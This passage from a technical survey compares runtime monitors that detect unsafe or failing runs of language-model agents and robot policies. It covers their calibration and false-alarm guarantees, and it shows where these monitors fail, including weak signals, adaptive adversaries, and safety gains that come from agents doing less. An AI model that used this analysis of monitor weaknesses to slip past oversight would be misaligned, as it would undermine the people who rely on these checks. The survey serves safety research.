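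The forecasts show how this could happen. The probability of a violation within five steps is between 56% and 67% from every risk level in data handling, and below 5% from every level in system administration and code debugging. With a threshold of 50%, for example, the agent's actions don't change the verdict in any of these three categories. The result is therefore not evidence that the running state helps separate safe from unsafe runs of the same kind of task.

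The labels also favour the monitor because they follow its own rules. If a judge correctly accepts an email with a properly cleaned summary, that decision therefore counts as a miss.

### Changes in a robot's plan

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position, and outputs motor commands. Many of these models plan a chunk of H actions, execute the first s, and then plan a new chunk from a new image. Successive chunks therefore overlap in H − s steps. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap to predict failures.

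Let a(i|t) be the action that the robot plans at time t for step i. The temporal consistency error at time t is the average of

( a(i|t−s) − a(i|t) )²

over the overlapping steps and the dimensions of the action. Suppose a robot with one motor plans the speeds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, executes the first two, and plans again. If the new chunk starts with 0.3 and 0.4, the error is zero. If it starts with −0.1 and −0.2, the error is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26. A robot that keeps changing its mind about the next second of motion has a persistently high error, although a single high value may just be a sensible response to an object that slipped.

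ActProbe combines this error with the overall size of the current chunk, since oversized corrections often come before a failure. At each new chunk, a small recurrent network takes both numbers and the share of the time limit that has passed. This network, an LSTM (long short-term memory), carries a hidden state from step to step, starting from an embedding of the task description. It outputs a failure probability, and the alarm goes off when the highest probability so far exceeds a threshold. Conformal calibration on successful runs sets this threshold so that at most 15% of new successful runs trigger the alarm.

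The comparison is with probes on the robot policy's hidden states, which Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAFE*. They take the activation e_t from the policy's last layer at every planning step, and train two kinds of detector on labels for the whole run. The per-step detector scores each activation separately with a small network g and adds up the scores:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

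The recurrent detector passes the activations through an LSTM instead. For both detectors, Gu and colleagues use successful runs to calibrate an alarm limit that varies over time.

Tracking changes in the plan could in principle lower a monitor's minimum error for these robot policies because, unlike a language-model agent, they receive only the current observation. Their activations can therefore reflect only what can be inferred about the previous plan from the current scene.

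Huang and colleagues compared the detectors in simulation, using the first quarter of each run. On tasks that were in the training data, ActProbe had an average AUROC of 0.773 and the per-step SAFE detector had 0.762. The difference was much larger on new tasks, where ActProbe had 0.738 and SAFE had 0.648.

Several things other than history could explain the lead on new tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest one: hidden states mix the robot's behaviour with the appearance of the scene, so a probe trained on them overfits to familiar tasks. A monitor that uses two numbers about motion is less likely to overfit in this way.

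ActProbe also benefits from the task description. In a test on five groups of household tasks, it averaged 0.768 with the description and 0.673 without it, while the per-step SAFE detector averaged 0.657. Removing the description cut ActProbe's lead from 11 points to less than 2, and it did worse than SAFE in two groups. SAFE has indirect access to the instruction, because the policy takes it as input, but doesn't receive a separate embedding of it.

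Elapsed time is a third possible cause. Suppose a successful run stops when the task is done, after 40 of the allowed 100 steps, and a failed run continues to the limit. If the first quarter means a quarter of each run's length, it ends at step 10 for the success and step 25 for the failure. A detector whose score rises with time would then rank the failure higher. ActProbe takes elapsed time as an input, and the per-step SAFE score also grows with every step. Huang and colleagues don't report a detector that uses only elapsed time, so the size of this effect is unknown.

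Changing the training target alone can shift results by this much. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) train failure detectors with temporal-difference learning, which trains the score at each step to match the score at the next step and uses the outcome directly only for the last score. Their method produced competitive failure predictions from the policy's action probabilities, which earlier work had judged insufficient. When Huang and colleagues applied the method to the recurrent SAFE detector, keeping the detector's inputs and network the same, the AUROC rose by up to 0.05 in some settings and fell by up to 0.11 in others. A lead of 0.09 between detectors with different inputs, networks and task information is therefore weak evidence for any one cause.

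A small trial on a real humanoid robot was less encouraging for every detector. Over 24 attempts to pick up a pear or a milk carton, ActProbe was right 11 times, the per-step SAFE detector 5 times, and a simpler consistency check once. On each attempt, either an alarm that always sounds or one that never sounds would be right, so the better of the two would have been right at least 12 times, more than any of the detectors.

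### Prediction errors as evidence

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses outcomes to estimate how wrong a robot's world model is. It builds on the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues. That filter computes a safety value V for the predicted next latent state and switches to a backup policy if V is at or below a threshold δ. If the world model is wrong, V may be too high and the backup policy may take over too late.

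At every step, their filter compares the latent ẑ_t that the world model predicted with the latent z_t that the encoder infers from the new observation:

e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖

In one of their simulations, a car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. If the camera does not show whether the ground is slippery, two cars with the same position and heading produce identical images, even if only one is in the zone. An encoder that reads one image therefore gives both cars the same latent. The world model predicts that each car will move 10 cm in the next step. The car on normal ground does, but the car in the zone moves 15 cm, and the 5 cm error reveals the hidden difference.

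The filter needs the previous latent, the action and the outcome to compute this error. A recurrent latent such as theirs could in principle record the surprise, but training without slippery zones provides no training signal for the encoder to do so. The method works only if the hidden variable affects the latent, which it does not in the two-variable system with c = 0.

The filter then turns the errors into caution. It stores the past errors and takes a high quantile of them as a radius q around the next predicted latent. The quantile adapts through

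α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and the radius is the (1 − α_t) quantile. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, as in the experiments, a single error outside the radius lowers α_t from 0.20 to 0.16. The next radius is then at the 84th percentile of past errors instead of the 80th. An error inside the radius raises α_t to 0.21.

Finally, the filter looks for the least safe latent within the radius,

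V̄(ẑ_{t+1}) = min{ V(z) : ‖z − ẑ_{t+1}‖ ≤ min(q_{t+1}, q_max) },

and the backup policy takes over if V̄ ≤ δ. The cap q_max, which comes from earlier runs, keeps the search from drifting to latents that correspond to no real scene. The search roughly doubles the computing time, from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often errors exceed the radius, not that the system is safe. With the settings of their simulated robot arm, and if new runs resemble the calibration runs, there is at least a 95% chance that errors exceed the radius in at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of a run's T steps, or 47% for a run of 100 steps. The error also has no direction, so a car that moves more slowly than predicted produces the same e_t as one that moves too fast, and the filter becomes more cautious in both cases.

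Cao and Bansal compared their method with the unadapted filter and two other methods, UNISafe and ACoFi. UNISafe treats a latent as unsafe if an ensemble of world-model predictors gives conflicting predictions of what comes next. In the slippery zone, the predictors made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed below the limit until the car crashed. ACoFi adjusts its threshold using a score, the gap between the learned value function and its training target. This score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. ACoFi also keeps a record of past scores, but both quantities it compares come from the learned value function. If that function has learned from a faulty world model, the gap can be small even when both quantities are wrong for the actual road.

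In a hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of the four filters under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. When the camera images reaching the filters were 10 steps old, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe both did well, while the unadapted filter and ACoFi prevented very few failures.

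These comparisons don't separate the effect of using outcomes from the effect of being more cautious. Because the minimum V̄ can never be higher than V at the predicted latent, the new filter intervenes in every state where the unadapted one would, and in some where it would not. This would be true even if the radius were unrelated to the errors. A filter with a constant radius of the same average size would separate the two effects, but Cao and Bansal don't report one. They found that the new filter preserved task performance, which counts against caution as the whole explanation, although more runs in the simulated arm task ended unfinished. The slippery car is the clearest sign that outcomes contributed, because the error rose sharply when the car entered the zone and the safety value fell in response.

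### A learned summary of the trajectory

Human designers chose the three variables of the running safety state. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train their system to select what to keep. It classifies a complete agent trajectory τ, such as a finished log or a plan the agent has not yet executed.

A language model called the compressor processes the trajectory followed by 16 extra vectors. Its hidden states at those 16 positions form the summary S. A second copy of the model, the reader, processes the trajectory followed by S, and a linear classifier on its last hidden state outputs the probability that the trajectory is unsafe. The system flags the trajectory if this probability exceeds 0.5. Training uses one label per trajectory and adjusts only the 16 vectors, a small adapter in the compressor, and the linear classifier.

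Hong and colleagues state a condition under which S would preserve everything relevant. Suppose hidden risk factors R explain the label, so that the trajectory says nothing more about Y once R is known. If

P(R | τ) = P(R | S), then P(Y | τ) = P(Y | S).

In the proof, P(Y | τ) is the sum of P(Y | R) · P(R | τ) over all values of R, and P(R | S) then replaces P(R | τ). Under this condition, S is as good as a belief state for the risk factors. A second result covers summaries that meet the condition only approximately. The probability of "unsafe" given the trajectory and the probability given the summary differ by at most the total variation distance between P(R | τ) and P(R | S). For example, if a single yes-or-no risk factor has probability 0.9 given the trajectory and 0.6 given the summary, the gap is at most 0.3.

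Training does not enforce the condition. The risk factors are unlabeled, and a single yes-or-no label per trajectory gives little information about them. The compressor can therefore reach a low training loss with a shortcut that happens to match the labels. The reader also receives the full trajectory, so the loss can be low even if S omits most of the evidence. Hong and colleagues call the condition strong and unlikely to hold exactly, and they don't estimate the distance in the second result.

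Because the model computes the summary S from the trajectory τ, even a perfect summary would not lower the minimum error of a monitor that already reads τ. If using S improves on a classifier given the same trajectory, it must do so by making the information in τ easier to use.

This applies to the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, where Hong and colleagues trained all parameters of the same language model on the same data, with the same limit of 32,000 tokens per trajectory. Another baseline, MAGE, keeps a 512-token text memory and updates it during the trajectory. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-8B.

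| Test set | Fine-tuning | MAGE | TRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASSEBench | 80.2% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| Pre-Ex-Bench | 90.5% | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| R-Judge | 92.4% | 92.6% | 93.4% |

TRACE's advantage is large on ASSEBench, but on the other two sets it is no larger than the variation between training runs. TRACE processes each trajectory twice and needs about twice as much memory as the fine-tuned model (32 GB against 15 GB), so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

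The comparison with MAGE could in principle show an information gain, because MAGE's 512-token memory has to drop details before their importance is clear. Hong and colleagues sorted long cases by the kind of evidence they contain. On cases with a few risky passages in a long harmless text, MAGE was 61.3% accurate and TRACE 70.1%. On cases where an early clue matters only in light of a much later event, MAGE fell to 51.8%, while TRACE was at 71.2%. This fits with MAGE losing early clues, but the fine-tuned model, which had the entire text, reached only 54.1% on the second group. Access to the early clue was therefore not enough, and the difference between TRACE and MAGE may also come from how each system learned to use it.

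A test of text length has a similar problem. As the context grew from nothing to more than 8,000 words, the share of cases handled safely fell from 79% to 76% with TRACE and from 78% to 55% with MAGE. To build the longer contexts, Hong and colleagues sorted the paragraphs by relevance to the safety issue, most relevant first. The test therefore measures resistance to irrelevant text rather than memory for the order of events.

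Removing S, the compressor, cut accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%. The reader still had the whole trajectory, so this drop doesn't measure the value of history. Removing the compressor also left almost nothing for training to adjust.

A better experiment replaced each summary with one from another trajectory that had the same label and a similar length. Accuracy on Pre-Ex-Bench fell from 92.1% to 82.5%. If the summaries had contained only a verdict, the swap would not have lowered accuracy, because the labels matched. The reader must therefore use details specific to each trajectory.

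### Comparisons that change little besides history

Some of these studies include pairs of detectors that differ only in memory, and none of the pairs shows a consistent gain from more memory. The table gives average AUROCs for detectors that process each step separately and for recurrent ones. The last two rows come from one robot policy, with the consistency error between successive plans as the signal.

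| Input and source | Tasks | Per-step network | Recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states, Gu and colleagues | In training data | 0.814 | 0.823 |
| Hidden states, Gu and colleagues | New | 0.780 | 0.770 |
| Hidden states, Huang and colleagues | In training data | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| Hidden states, Huang and colleagues | New | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Plan changes, Huang and colleagues | In training data | 0.643 | 0.681 |
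| Plan changes, Huang and colleagues | New | 0.705 | 0.696 |

The recurrent network is clearly better only for plan changes on familiar tasks. On two other measures of plan change that Huang and colleagues tried, it was about 0.01 worse in three comparisons and 0.01 better in the fourth.

These pairs don't compare memory with no memory, because the per-step SAFE detector adds up its scores over the run and a plan change already involves two chunks. The two SAFE detectors also use different loss functions. One of the simpler baselines in *SAFE* comes closer to a single-timestep classifier. It scores each activation by whether it lies nearer to activations from failed runs or from successful ones, and it carries forward only the highest score so far. Its average AUROC was 0.813 on familiar tasks, within 0.01 of the recurrent detector's, and 0.739 on new tasks, where the gap was larger. That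 larger gap could come from the recurrent detector's memory or from its trained network, which the baseline lacks.

For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent is the judge that Dhodapkar and Pishori tested with and without the last three actions in its prompt. With those actions, it detected 22 of the 38 violations instead of 20, but it flagged 16 of the 34 safe runs instead of 13. The extra history made the judge flag more runs but no better at telling violations from safe runs, at least by labels that follow the other monitor's rules. Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a version of their own monitor that also uses the previous risk level. It detected the same share of violations and flagged the same share of safe runs as the original, although two levels predict the next one better than one does. Since the task category alone could produce those shares, this is a poor test of whether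 the extra level matters.

The evidence that history can supply missing information therefore comes from individual cases where the designers know what the current input lacks, such as the file that was read before an email or the slippery ground under a car. The averages above combine these cases with many others in which the current input may be enough.

History might help more on longer tasks. On five multi-stage household tasks, such as restocking a pantry, Huang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.809 for the recurrent SAFE detector and 0.747 for the per-step one. But on new tasks with OpenVLA, a robot policy that plans one action at a time, the recurrent detector scored 0.559 and the per-step detector 0.679. Each figure averages only three training runs, so these results don't establish when a robot's failure detector needs a longer memory.

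## When is the latest score as good as a longer history?

Many monitors score a running system after every step, so the easiest history to keep is the list of past scores. How much that list helps depends on what the monitor read to produce the latest score. If a judge rereads the whole log each time, its latest score can already reflect all the information its earlier scores were based on, but if it reads only the current action, the earlier scores may contain evidence that the latest one lacks.

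### When earlier scores are redundant

Let H_t be everything available to the monitor up to step t, and let Y = 1 if the run ends in harm. Suppose the score is the exact probability of harm given all of it:

S_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t)

Each earlier score is a function of an earlier history, which is part of H_t. Anyone who knows H_t can therefore compute the earlier scores. To find the probability of harm given only the list of scores, average over all the histories that produce that list:

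P(Y = 1 | S_1, …, S_t) = E[ P(Y = 1 | H_t) | S_1, …, S_t ] = E[ S_t | S_1, …, S_t ] = S_t

The list of scores therefore gives the same estimate as the latest score alone, and the same minimum error, however one weights misses and false alarms. For this one label, the latest score can serve as a belief state. For example, a run whose score rose from 0.1 to 0.4 is exactly as dangerous as one whose score fell from 0.7 to 0.4.

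A calibrated score can ignore most of the history, so calibration alone doesn't make the latest score as good as a longer history. In the file example, a monitor that reads only the latest noisy bit is perfectly calibrated if it outputs 0.79 for "read" and 0.045 for "not read". But when a score of 0.79 follows one of 0.045, the two readings cancel out, and the monitor should accept a request that it would flag based on the latest score alone.

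Earlier scores help in this case because each score has its own noise and doesn't use the readings before it. They can also help a judge that sees only the last three actions. Once reading the file is no longer one of those actions, an earlier high score may be the only remaining sign of it.

Even an exact probability of harm isn't enough to decide whether the monitor should wait. Suppose two runs both have a score of 0.4, meaning a 40% probability of harm. In the first, the next step will reveal whether the file is confidential, while in the second, no new information will arrive before the email goes out. Waiting a step makes sense only in the first run.

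### False alarms over a whole run

False alarms add up over the steps of a run. If each check of a safe run has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the checks all cover nearly the same text, their errors mostly coincide and the rate for the run may stay close to 1%. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per step or per run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of activation monitors for language-model agents, makes this unit part of any claim about a monitor.

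The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error by the number of steps, as *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) does for missed violations. If the monitor has at most a δ/H chance of missing a violation at each of H steps, the probability of an unsafe run is at most δ. The proof adds the risks of the steps and assumes that each step resembles the calibration examples.

This takes a lot of data. With δ = 5% and H = 100, the limit per step is 0.05%. Conformal calibration with n examples can't guarantee an error below 1/(n + 1), so it needs at least 1,999 recorded violations. Alternatively, one can calibrate on whole runs and count one error if the monitor misses any violation in a run. Then 19 violating runs are enough to set a threshold that limits the share of violating runs missed to 5%.

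Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use whole runs to control false alarms. Their monitor tries to stop agents that are heading for a wrong answer, so a false alarm is an alarm in a run that would have succeeded. An alarm occurs somewhere in a run exactly when the run's highest danger score exceeds the threshold. They therefore record the highest score in each of n successful runs, sort these maxima, and use the k-th lowest as the threshold, where k is the smallest number with

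P( Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k ) ≤ δ.

The threshold is too low only if at least k of the recorded maxima fall below the level that a share 1 − α of successful runs stay under. By the binomial formula, the chance of this is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, at most a share α of new successful runs trigger an alarm.

With α and δ both at 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs, and with exactly 59 the threshold is the highest of the runs' maximum scores. With α at 1% and δ still at 5%, it needs at least 299. Scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, but the runs must be independent and new runs must come from the same distribution. An attacker or a new kind of task can break that assumption.

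### Tests that accumulate evidence

Sadhuka and colleagues' system, e-valuator, also combines the scores in a run. It compares how likely the scores so far are in failed runs and in successful ones:

M_t = p_fail(s_1, …, s_t) / p_success(s_1, …, s_t)

This ratio starts at 1. In a successful run, its expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. It is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value in a successful run is at most 1, whenever one stops. Ville's inequality then gives

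P( M_t ever reaches 1/α | successful run ) ≤ α.

If each run stops when M_t first reaches 1/α, the expected value of M_t at the stopping point is still at most 1. M_t is at least 1/α in every run that reaches the threshold, so at most a fraction α of runs can reach it. This bound holds for runs of any length, and setting the threshold requires no calibration data.

With the noisy bit from the file example, each "read" multiplies M_t by 9 and each "not read" divides it by 9, just as they change the odds. At α = 5%, the threshold is 20, so the alarm goes off once "read" results outnumber "not read" results by two, when M_t is 81. If the errors are independent, the alarm has a 1 in 81 (1.2%) chance of ever going off in a safe run. In an unsafe run, the alarm takes 2.5 readings on average. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first "read" would flag 65% of safe runs within ten steps.

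Ville's inequality requires the exact ratio, which nobody knows for real scores. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it with a logistic regression for each step, trained to predict success from the scores so far. Errors in the estimate can break the inequality's guarantee, so they set the threshold from the maxima of M_t in successful runs. The guarantee for this threshold holds even if the estimated ratio is poor.

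Cumulative-sum detection (CUSUM) suits runs that begin normally and go wrong at an unknown moment. *CUSP* (2026), which warns off-road vehicles of hazards ahead, uses the standard form:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k), with C_0 = 0

Here z_t measures how far the current hazard score is above its usual level, in units of its normal variation, and k is an allowance subtracted at each step. The alarm goes off when C_t reaches a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a score that stays 1.5 units above normal adds 1 at each step and triggers the alarm on the fourth step. A single spike of 3 units adds 2.5, which disappears over the next five normal steps. Because C_t can't fall below zero, a long quiet stretch does not delay a later alarm.

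*Bistable by Construction* (2026) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page and the proof of its asymptotic optimality to Lorden in 1971. Asymptotic optimality here means that, as false alarms become rare, no rule with the same average time between them has a shorter worst-case delay. The result assumes independent observations with known distributions before and after the change. It doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm in a whole run, and a safe run that continues long enough will normally have one.

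Engineers who lack those distributions must set h from data. *CUSP* uses the smallest h that would have caused no more than a chosen number of alarms per hour on a short warm-up drive, so the rate carries over only to similar driving. *CURA* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents that operate a computer. It does not guarantee that the alarm will detect failures or keep the agent safe, and it needs recalibration when conditions change.

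### One threshold against the score history

By Bayes' rule, M_t equals the odds of failure given the scores so far, divided by the odds before any scores. If each score were the exact probability of failure given the whole history, the odds given the scores so far would depend only on the latest score. M_t would then rise and fall with that score, and e-valuator would be equivalent to a fixed threshold on it. For example, if 30% of runs fail and α is 5%, M_t reaches its threshold of 20 when the latest score reaches 0.90. E-valuator can therefore rank runs better than the latest score only if the scores are not exact probabilities of failure given the history.

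Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested how much this matters for real scores. Their CRC Monitor (for conformal risk control) raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a threshold λ. Let R(λ) be the share of n safe calibration runs in which this happens at any step. They choose the largest λ with

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 99 safe runs and ε = 20%, the threshold may cause false alarms on up to 19 of those runs, because (19 + 1)/100 = 0.20. The false-alarm rate on new runs of the same kind, averaged over possible calibration sets, is then at most 20%.

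Each score was based on the transcript up to that point. In the maths test, a reward model from Alibaba rated the steps of solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. In the test on red-team conversations, where people tried to draw harmful replies from a model, Llama Guard read the conversation up to the current turn. In the third test, on FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, a small model trained for the task scored the text up to each token. The comparison therefore shows what a monitor gains from remembering old scores, but not whether it can do without the old text or whether one activation is enough.

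Schirmer and colleagues present most of their results as curves. A news summary of the study, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, gives these approximate values for a 20% false-alarm limit. In the maths rows, a bad run is one with a wrong answer.

| Task | Bad runs caught: CRC Monitor | Bad runs caught: e-valuator | Share of run before alarm: CRC Monitor | Share of run before alarm: e-valuator |
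| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-team conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The latest score did about as well as the history in three of the four rows. In the fourth, the red-team conversations, e-valuator caught 22 points more. Llama Guard was not built to judge unfinished conversations, so its scores are probably further from the ideal, and a history of scores can add more.

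CRC Monitor's earlier alarms are weaker evidence in its favour than they look, because each monitor's delay is averaged over only the bad runs it catches. For example, e-valuator could catch the same 32% of red-team conversations just as early, and another 22% only after 97% of the conversation. Its average delay would then be 55%, even though it was no slower on the conversations that both monitors caught.

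The choice of score mattered much more than the choice of rule. For Mistral's maths solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the reward model with the lowest token probability in each step, which the generating model provides with almost no extra computation. Near a 30% false-alarm limit, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50% for all four monitors they tested, including two versions of e-valuator. Using earlier scores therefore did not make up for a weak signal. The version of e-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality also exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral, which can happen when the ratio is estimated.

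Sadhuka and colleagues found a larger benefit from history. In one test, an agent answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the probability of success after each tool call, again from the whole trajectory so far. With a 40% false-alarm limit, e-valuator caught 78% of failing runs, while a threshold on single scores, calibrated the same way, caught 36%.

However, the actual false-alarm rate was 31% for the history monitor and 12% for the single-score monitor. If the single-score monitor also flagged 22% of its remaining runs at random, its false-alarm rate would rise to 31% and it would catch 50% of failing runs. At equal false-alarm rates, the advantage of history is thus at most 28 points instead of 42. Part of this advantage may arise because the judge tends to write its estimates as round numbers. Many runs would then share the same lowest score, and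 a list of scores can break such ties.

### Forecasts from the current state

Some monitors classify a predicted future latent instead of a history of past ones. A world model computes the prediction from the current latent and the planned actions, so the prediction adds no information about the case beyond those inputs and can't lower the minimum error. It may be easier to classify, though, because the world model has learned from many unlabelled recordings how scenes change. A simple probe on its output may therefore need fewer labelled failures to train.

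*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) tests this on a two-armed robot that grasps cups, boxes, pencils and towels. Shortly before the gripper closes, the monitor takes a short history of camera images and the robot's planned actions. The world model predicts the latents step by step until just after the gripper closes. A linear probe, trained on roughly 250 labelled attempts per object, then estimates the chance of failure. The table shows AUROCs on 50 live attempts per object.

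| Detector | Cup | Box | Pencil | Towel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the current latent | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.862 |
| Direct linear baseline, no step-by-step forecast | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.833 | 0.898 |
| World model, one camera | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.907 | 0.890 |
| ContactGuard, three cameras | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

ContactGuard's average AUROC is 0.940, compared with 0.842 for the current latent. The direct baseline achieves about half of that gain (0.892) without a step-by-step forecast. It nearly matches ContactGuard on boxes and towels but is clearly worse on cups and pencils. The comparison between ContactGuard and the current latent mixes two effects. The planned actions and earlier images add information, which can lower the minimum error, while the forecast can only make that information easier to use. On boxes, the live monitor caught every failing grasp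 but also stopped a quarter of the good ones.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts to monitor language-model agents. Its world model carries a recurrent latent through the whole trajectory, so it is a history monitor even though it never rereads the log. It uses the latent and the proposed action to predict the next latent and derive two scores, one for immediate hazards and one for accumulating risk. It smooths the second score with a moving average and a recent-window average, and sets its alarm thresholds from safe trajectories.

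If the second score were an exact probability of harm, smoothing would make it worse. Averaging scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.37, which dilutes the newest evidence with older estimates. Smoothing can help if the scores are noisy, and DreamGuard adds some noise by drawing part of its latent at random at each step. Averaging several draws at the current step would reduce that noise without bringing in old scores.

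Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long-horizon trajectories and took 25 milliseconds per call. DreamGuard's memory, forecast and smoothing could each be responsible for the early warnings, and these figures don't separate their effects.

### More prediction, with mixed results

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, varied how much predictions influence an agent. In the first setting, the agent had no predictor. In the second, it could consult one. In the third, the predictor checked proposed actions and blocked risky ones until the agent revised them. The predictor was normally the same language model as the agent. The table shows the results in that order. Digital tasks are scored from 0 to 100, and household tasks are reported as the percentage that the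 agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Model | Digital tasks: safety | Digital tasks: completion | Household tasks: safe success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 73.4 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 84.4 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 24.2 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 70.1 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 20.0 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 62.5 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 84.2 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 28.9 → 21.2 |
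| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 75.1 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 83.3 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 22.0 → 26.0 |

Mandatory checks improved safety on digital tasks for all four models, but safe success on household tasks rose for only one. The household figures are noisy. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional predictor on those tasks, so the predictions can't have caused its drop from 27.5% to 22.0%, and most of the other household changes are smaller than this drop.

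Foresight also explains only part of the digital gains. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions for Qwen with irrelevant text, safety rose by another 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. With inverted predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. Similarly, a robot filter can meet its miss target by refusing most actions.

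They also ran each of Qwen's proposed actions in a separate sandbox and gave the agent the actual result. Unlike a forecast, this result is new information and can lower the minimum error. The safety score was 84.7 with actual results and 85.1 with ordinary predictions, so poor forecasts of the next step were probably not the main problem in this test. Violations still occurred later in the runs. When Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to predict risks in recorded runs, several missed many more risks beyond the first step. Overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most steps are safe.

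### What a longer history costs

Mandatory prediction used 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction on digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Keeping a list of scores takes almost no computation by comparison. E-valuator's regressions run on a laptop. Most of the computation goes into running the verifier that produces each score, which a single-threshold monitor also needs.

The delay from waiting for evidence to accumulate can be a bigger drawback than the extra computation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replays sequential detectors on 48 recorded streams of four agent tasks each. Without a monitor, a stream had an average of 2.00 violations. One detector stopped 31 streams, after an average of 2.68 tasks, and let the other 17 run to the end. An average of 1.56 violations per stream still happened, so the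 detector prevented only 0.44. For runs this short, the paper recommends restricting what the agent can access and checking its actions directly.

Labels for long runs are also scarce. E-valuator trains a separate regression for each step, using only the runs that last that long. If there are 300 runs and 10% of those remaining end at each step, about 36 are left after 20 steps, too few to fit a regression on 20 scores reliably. A single threshold is only one number, and it can be fitted using every safe run.

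A monitor can also learn to predict failure from run length, as failure probes can. If most runs that reach step 20 fail, the regression for that step gives every such run a high chance of failure, almost regardless of its scores. *CURA* explicitly includes length in its task-level risk score, because failed runs tend to be longer. When users bring harder tasks that take longer to finish, a monitor that relies on length can raise false alarms on runs that are going well.
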